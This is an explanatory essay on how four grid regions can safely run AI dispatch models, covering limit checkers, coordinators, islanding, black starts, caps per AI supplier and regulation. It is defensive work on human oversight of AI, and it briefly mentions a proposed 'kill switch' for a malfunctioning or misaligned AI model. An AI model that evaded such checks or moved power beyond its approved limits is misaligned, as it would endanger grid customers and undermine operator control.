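The regions can benefit from using different software, but differences in their safety limits are harmful. They have to agree on the frequency target, each region's share of the reserves, and the thresholds at which equipment disconnects, and they need compatible voltage limits. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists differences in voltage regulation among the causes of the Iberian blackout, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the expert panel wants standard protection settings across the EU.

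Each region also needs a model of its neighbours' grids, because a line that fails in North can overload one in South. The Common Information Model (CIM) is an international standard for describing lines, transformers and plants and how they connect. South can use CIM to export its grid model from one company's software, and North can load that model into another company's software. Control centres exchange live readings through the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP). Each pair of centres agrees on which readings each may receive from the other. ICCP can also carry switching commands, but the four regions leave that function off.

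A shared format can cause several regions to fail at once. If all four regions use the same software library to read CIM files, one malformed file could crash all four import programs. Each region should therefore test new files on a separate computer and keep using the last good model if a file fails.

Finally, the regions need one set of limits on the power that may cross each border.

### What they keep separate

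Each region keeps the legal authority to run its own grid and to refuse any schedule. It chooses its own AI model and hosting and decides when to install updates. No password or certificate works in more than one region, so an intruder who steals West's credentials can't use them in North.

The AI suppliers don't need a permanent connection into the control network either. CISA recommends pushing data out to the AI, using one-way links where the data has to cross into business networks. Schedules can come back through a channel that accepts only a list of plants, times and outputs. CISA also tells operators to ask whether a product can run on their own premises or without constant internet access. It advises them to log the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them from a person's.

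The suppliers should preferably come from more than one country. CISA warns that a foreign company may have to follow its own government's directions, even against its customer's interests. Every year, the regions should also repeat the joint test on recorded disturbances, described earlier, and replace any model that too often fails together with another.

### A limit checker between the AI and the equipment

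Before a schedule reaches any power plant, a separate program checks it against the physics of the grid. Suppose South's AI proposes to raise one plant's output by 400 MW and lower others by the same total. Line 1 carries 700 MW and has a limit of 1,000 MW, and line 2 carries 500 MW. Line 1 would take 40 per cent of the change and line 2 would take 20 per cent, raising their flows to 860 MW and 580 MW, which both look safe.

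If line 2 then failed, half its flow would move to line 1, which would carry 860 + 290 = 1,150 MW. The checker therefore rejects the schedule. For a change of x megawatts, the condition is

700 + 0.4x + 0.5 · (500 + 0.2x) ≤ 1,000

so this plant could safely add only 100 MW. The checker shouldn't simply reduce the increase to 100 MW, though, because the other plants would still lower their output by 400. It keeps the last safe schedule and alerts the staff, who can ask the AI for a new one or make one themselves.

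The checker also needs limits on how fast and how far outputs may change in total, since a series of small changes can add up to a dangerous one. It should confirm that its measurements are recent. It also needs some readings that are independent of the AI's data. Otherwise, if that data wrongly shows a switch as closed, the checker will repeat the AI's error. The AI supplier should have no access to the checker's code or settings.

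If a checker raises too many false alarms, staff may start to override it without looking. A five-minute dispatch produces 288 schedules a day. If one schedule in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one appears about once every 35 days. A checker that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of safe schedules raises about three false alarms a day, or about 100 for every dangerous schedule. For this reason, CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real problems. It also recommends thresholds at which a system returns to conventional software. South might set its threshold at three rejected schedules in an hour.

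The checker has to cover voltage and plants' ability to absorb reactive power as well as line flows, since checking line flows alone wouldn't have prevented the Iberian blackout.

### A coordinator that can't operate equipment

Every hour the four regions send their grid models to a coordinator, which merges them and publishes limits for each border. The coordinator has no login for any switch or power plant, so an intruder who takes over its computers can publish false limits but can't disconnect anything.

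The regions also calculate the limits for their own borders, and the lowest figure applies. If the coordinator allows 1,800 MW from North to South but South calculates 1,700 MW, the limit is 1,700 MW. An error that makes a figure too high therefore does no harm unless every calculation contains it. One that makes a figure too low could suddenly cut South's imports, so any change of more than 20 per cent from the previous hour needs confirmation by telephone.

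A federated system still needs someone to settle disputes about an overloaded line. The coordinator's staff can order a region to reduce the flow, as reliability coordinators do in North America, but the region's own staff carry out the order, which adds a minute or two. The regions can agree beforehand on automatic responses to the most common overloads.

Europe's regional coordination centres are close to this design. They assess grid security for several national operators. The operators generally have to carry out the actions the centres coordinate, unless doing so would violate the operators' own security limits. The centres also investigate major failures, and TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the separate group they set up to investigate the Iberian blackout. The centres' checks before that blackout had found no violation of the N-1 rule, so a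 coordinator's approval does not guarantee that the grid is secure.

The regions also need a fixed procedure for losing the coordinator:

1. If no valid message arrives for 15 minutes, each region keeps the current limits until the end of the hour and makes no new cross-border trades.
2. At the next hour, all four switch to lower limits that engineers calculated for the season. The limit from North to South becomes 1,200 MW, and South replaces the missing 300 MW from its own plants.
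3. Frequency control continues as usual, because area control error needs only the frequency and the border meters.
4. The regions return to the coordinator's limits at the start of an hour, after all four have confirmed by telephone that they have the same file.

The lower limits waste some cheap power, but they let the regions keep operating for days. If the regions had to negotiate new limits during the failure, they would probably do it badly.

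### Updates and manual operation

The four AI models come from different developers, so their updates already differ. Staging updates matters more for components that several regions share, such as operating systems or the library that reads ICCP messages. West, which has 12 per cent of demand, installs these updates first while the other regions wait. If a fault appears once every ten days on average, a two-week wait has a 75 per cent chance of revealing it, and a four-week wait has a 94 per cent chance.

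A fault that appears only in an ice storm could go unnoticed during both waiting periods, so engineers should also run the update against recordings of past emergencies. CISA recommends trying updates first on test equipment, then on realistic systems with real control hardware, and finally on the live system. Security updates can't wait for weeks, so two regions might install an urgent one on the same day and the other two a day later. If the update is faulty, half the area is still on the old version.

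Manual operation has two levels. In the first, staff switch off the AI but keep the conventional state estimator and dispatch program. In the second, they have lost those too and work by telephone with printed procedures. Dispatch is a high-consequence use of AI. Stewart and colleagues suggest that such uses, including autonomous protection, may need a fallback and a manual mode, while customers' energy reports can be more automated.

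Staff lose these skills without practice. Suppose each region runs one eight-hour shift a month without AI. With three desks in the control room, that gives 36 places a year, or two for each of 18 staff. That is little practice for a skill they may need at 4 am in a storm, so they should also practise the harder cases in a simulator. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings. Each drill should also have a measurable goal, such as producing a safe new schedule within 30 minutes.

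### Separating a region on purpose

Islanding can save a region from a spreading failure, or let it keep running when storms threaten the lines at its border, but it is dangerous without preparation. If South lost its 1,500 MW of imports while running 7,500 MW of generators with an inertia constant of 3 seconds, frequency would fall by 1.7 Hz per second and reach 49 Hz in 0.6 seconds.

With half an hour's warning, South can do much better.

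The best boundary for an island may not be the legal one. A hydroelectric plant three substations north of South's border produces 1,200 MW, but its district uses only 300 MW.

| Where South cuts | Demand inside | Generation inside | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the legal border | 8,000 MW | 6,500 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Beyond the hydroelectric plant | 8,300 MW | 7,700 MW | 600 MW |

The second cut is clearly better for South, but the plant is in North's territory. The two regions have to agree long beforehand who directs the plant while South is an island, and North has to confirm that it can do without it. The cut should also keep generators that naturally swing together on the same side, and pass through substations that have the equipment for reconnecting.

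South balances its supply and demand by raising its plants' output by 400 MW and asking factories and car-charging companies with suitable contracts to use 200 MW less. The flow across the planned cut falls to about zero, so frequency hardly moves when staff open the lines.

**Setting the frequency.** Most inverters are grid-following, meaning they measure the existing alternating wave and feed in current to match it. They can't run an island alone because there would be no wave to follow. The island needs grid-forming sources, either ordinary generators or batteries with inverters that produce their own voltage wave. South also switches its automatic generation control to respond only to frequency, since it no longer has border flows to correct.

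Losing a 700 MW plant would be a minor event for the whole area but could cause load shedding in the island. South therefore runs its largest plants at lower output and spreads production over more plants. It also has to check its relays, because inverters deliver less current into a short circuit than generators do, so some relays may fail to detect the fault.

**Reconnecting.** Before an open breaker closes, the voltage, frequency and phase angle on its two sides must nearly match. If the frequencies differ by 0.05 Hz, the angle between the two sides changes by 0.05 × 360 = 18 degrees per second. A breaker that may close only within 10 degrees on either side of a match therefore has about 1.1 seconds to do so. An automatic relay normally controls the closing. South adjusts its frequency slightly until the difference is small, closes one line, and adds the others once the flow is steady.

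In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian-controlled grid, ran on their own for a little over a day in a planned islanding, and then synchronised with Continental Europe. Their three national operators did this together after years of preparation, which included installing heavy spinning machines to add inertia.

### Restarting after a blackout

If the island fails and South loses all power, South needs a black start, a restart without outside power. Most power plants need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. South would restart roughly as follows.

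1. Staff open breakers throughout the region, so that no line or customer reconnects unexpectedly.
2. A plant that can start by itself comes on. This may be a hydroelectric plant, a gas turbine with a diesel starter or a grid-forming battery.
3. The plant sends power along a prepared route to a larger plant. An almost unloaded line raises the voltage, so staff connect reactors or add some customers to hold it down.
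4. They reconnect customers in small blocks, and raise output after each one.
5. When several such islands are stable, staff synchronise them with each other and then with the neighbouring regions.

The size of the blocks follows from the droop formula. If 400 MW of hydroelectric plant has a droop of 5 per cent and staff accept a fall of 0.5 Hz, or 1 per cent, the largest block is 400 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 80 MW. Frequency first dips below the level where it settles, so 40 MW would be more prudent. After a long outage, every refrigerator and heater also starts at once, so a district that normally uses 40 MW may briefly take 80 MW.

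The 2025 restoration of power in Spain and Portugal is a full-scale example. According to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), Spain had eight black-start islands running by 3:30 pm, three hours after the collapse, although some lines kept disconnecting. heise online adds that some plants meant for black starts didn't start, and several distribution companies and large customers had communication problems.

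These failures are a reason to have several starting plants in each region. If a plant starts four times out of five, a region with one such plant has a 20 per cent chance of failing to start. With three such plants that fail independently, the chance is 0.8 per cent. Testing keeps the plants reliable. Digital Substation reports a call for mandatory tests every three years and after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. A major update to a plant's AI controller should count as a significant change too.

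The AI dispatch models play little part in a black start, because their data links may have no power and few models will have been trained on a grid that is mostly shut down. Each region therefore needs staff, printed switching plans and telephones with their own power supply.

### Limits on how much power one controller may move

Existing rules contain several megawatt figures that look like caps. They mostly determine which security rules apply.

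| Figure | Who or what it covers | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW, Great Britain (planned) | Companies that remotely control smart appliances | National cybersecurity duties |
| 1,500 MW, NERC | Control centres of generator operators and balancing authorities | "Medium impact" security rules |
| 3,000 MW, NERC | Control centres of balancing authorities | "High impact" security rules |
| 3,000 MW, Continental Europe | A sudden loss anywhere in the synchronous area | Reserves large enough to cover it |

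NERC's *CIP-002-8* sets the American figures. FERC, the federal regulator, approved it on March 19, 2026, in *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). Its start date depends partly on that of a related standard, but the older version already had the same 1,500 MW threshold for generator operators, according to Power Magazine. In the four-region example, every region has more than 3,000 MW of generation, so even West's control room would need the strictest protection.

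Under one NERC criterion, computer systems shared within a single power station get a medium rating only if they could affect at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. The owner of a 2,000 MW station can avoid that rating under this criterion by splitting its controls into two independent halves. This gives owners a reason to limit how much capacity one system can affect, but doesn't require them to. NERC's list of covered organisations also excludes companies that only manage car chargers.

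Great Britain plans to regulate such companies. DESNZ's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation from the energy ministry, says that a compromised company controlling 300 MW could affect the grid when the grid is already vulnerable. That figure is the maximum capacity of all the company's devices, whether or not they are running, so a charging company would exceed it with just over 6,000 public 50-kilowatt chargers. The ministry expects the law to pass in spring 2027 and proposes that companies fully meet its security profile by the end of 2029.

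The British threshold is a tenth of Europe's reference incident, but the comparison is slightly misleading because Great Britain is a smaller synchronous area, whose operator prepares for losses of up to 1,800 MW. Counting maximum capacity overstates the risk from chargers, because most cars aren't charging at any one time. It can understate the risk from batteries, since a 300 MW fleet that switches from charging to discharging changes the balance of supply and demand by 600 MW.

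A larger gap is that the British proposal would not cover a manufacturer that only sends firmware updates to devices, even if it could reach several gigawatts of them. The proposed list of appliances also omits solar inverters, where a few manufacturers already have the most reach.

The four regions have reserves that cover 1,500 MW. They could prohibit each AI supplier's systems from changing the balance by more than 750 MW in 15 minutes without a person's approval. The reserves could then cover a faulty AI and the loss of a 750 MW plant at the same time. Each region's limit checker would enforce its part of the cap.

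The cap has to apply to each supplier across the whole area. If it applied to each operator and all four bought the same model, a single fault could move 4 × 750 = 3,000 MW, twice what the reserves cover. With a cap per supplier, four operators that use one model have to share 750 MW, which gives them a reason to choose different models. If the cap is too tight, staff would have to approve many routine changes, because demand can rise by more than 750 MW in 15 minutes on a winter morning.

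### Oversight of suppliers

A region can inspect its own control room but has little power over a global cloud or AI company. The European Union's financial regulators face the same problem with banks' technology suppliers, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is a possible template. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they depend too much on one supplier, and plan how to leave suppliers of critical services.

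The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use these registers to identify suppliers whose failure would affect much of the financial system. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each company has one of the authorities as its lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend their use of a supplier.

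The registers would be the most useful part for grids, because a regulator could use them to calculate how many megawatts depend on each company. But a grid version would need to correct weaknesses in the financial law. The overseer's recommendations don't bind the supplier, and the law sets no maximum market share. Suspending a supplier is also riskier for a grid operator, which can't close for a weekend to change systems.

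Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring a comparable system to energy. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains that regulators could designate critical suppliers, which would have to meet basic security standards. Companies would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of discovering it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The Bill had reached the report stage in the House of Lords, near the end of its passage, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

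Two proposed additions would affect concentration. In August 2026 the government floated a ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). This could keep out a hostile supplier, but if it removed two of five suppliers, the remaining three would each serve more of the grid. A member of the Lords also proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or became a weapon, which the government resisted (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). The switch could stop a misaligned model in all regions, but every operator that used the model would lose its dispatch tool. The switch would be safe only if those operators could already work without the model.

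### What the federation costs

Extra reserves could be the largest expense. Together the regions need 1,500 MW of reserves, but to survive as islands, each would need enough to replace its own largest plant.

| Region | Largest plant |
|---|---|
| North | 1,200 MW |
| East | 1,000 MW |
| South | 700 MW |
| West | 400 MW |

To be ready for a separation, the regions need 3,300 MW of reserves in total, 1,800 MW more than they need together. At an assumed price of $5 per megawatt per hour, keeping the extra reserves ready all year would cost about $79 million. Keeping them ready only during the 300 most dangerous hours would cost $2.7 million, but the regions would be unprepared for a separation that came without warning. Major failures can happen in mild weather, as the Iberian blackout did one spring day.

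Testing four models costs $16 million at the $4 million per model assumed earlier. If half of each model's $4 million pays for a simulator and test cases that all four can share, the total falls to $10 million. But shared tests can miss the same faults in every model, so each region should add test cases of its own.

A federated system is harder to staff than to fund. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about six people, allowing for leave and training. Four control rooms with three desks each therefore need 72 people, whereas one central room with six desks would need 36. Each region also needs someone who understands both power systems and machine learning well enough to challenge a supplier. Few people do, and AI companies can usually pay them more than West can.

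Small utilities carry the heaviest burden for their size. Each large load controller would spend roughly £180,000–£210,000 a year on additional cybersecurity, calculated from the British ministry's figures. A national charging company may hardly notice this cost, but a rural cooperative with similar duties would. Small utilities could negotiate contracts and run tests jointly, as long as they don't all buy the same model. If West still can't afford a competent control room, merging with a neighbour would be safer than keeping one that barely functions.

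Coordination is also slower in a federated system. If a power line between regions can safely run overloaded for 15 minutes and the regions take ten to agree on a remedy, they have only five left to carry it out. A single operator might decide in two minutes, which would leave 13.

Separate operators can investigate one another. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the Iberian blackout had not affected, led the inquiry into it. If one operator ran the whole continent's grid, investigators with comparable experience would have to come from outside the industry, or the operator would have to investigate itself.

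### Whether a federation is real

An organisation chart won't reveal whether regional operators could act on their own. These six tests should.

1. **Loss of the supplier.** Cut a region's connection to its AI supplier for a day without telling the control room beforehand. Customers should keep their power.
2. **Remote access.** List everyone who can change equipment in more than one region, including software suppliers, hosting companies and device manufacturers. Nobody on the list should be able to move more power than the shared reserves cover.
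3. **Refusal.** Look for schedules that each region's staff rejected in the past year, and what happened next. If they never rejected one, give them a plausible but unsafe schedule in a drill.
4. **Common origins.** Trace each region's AI model, hosting and weather data back to their sources. The failure of any one source should leave most regions with working tools.
5. **Loss of the coordinator.** Stop its messages for several hours. All regions should change to the same lower limits without a meeting.
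6. **Restart.** Start each region's black-start plants and energise the first lines, using only the people and equipment that would be available in a blackout.
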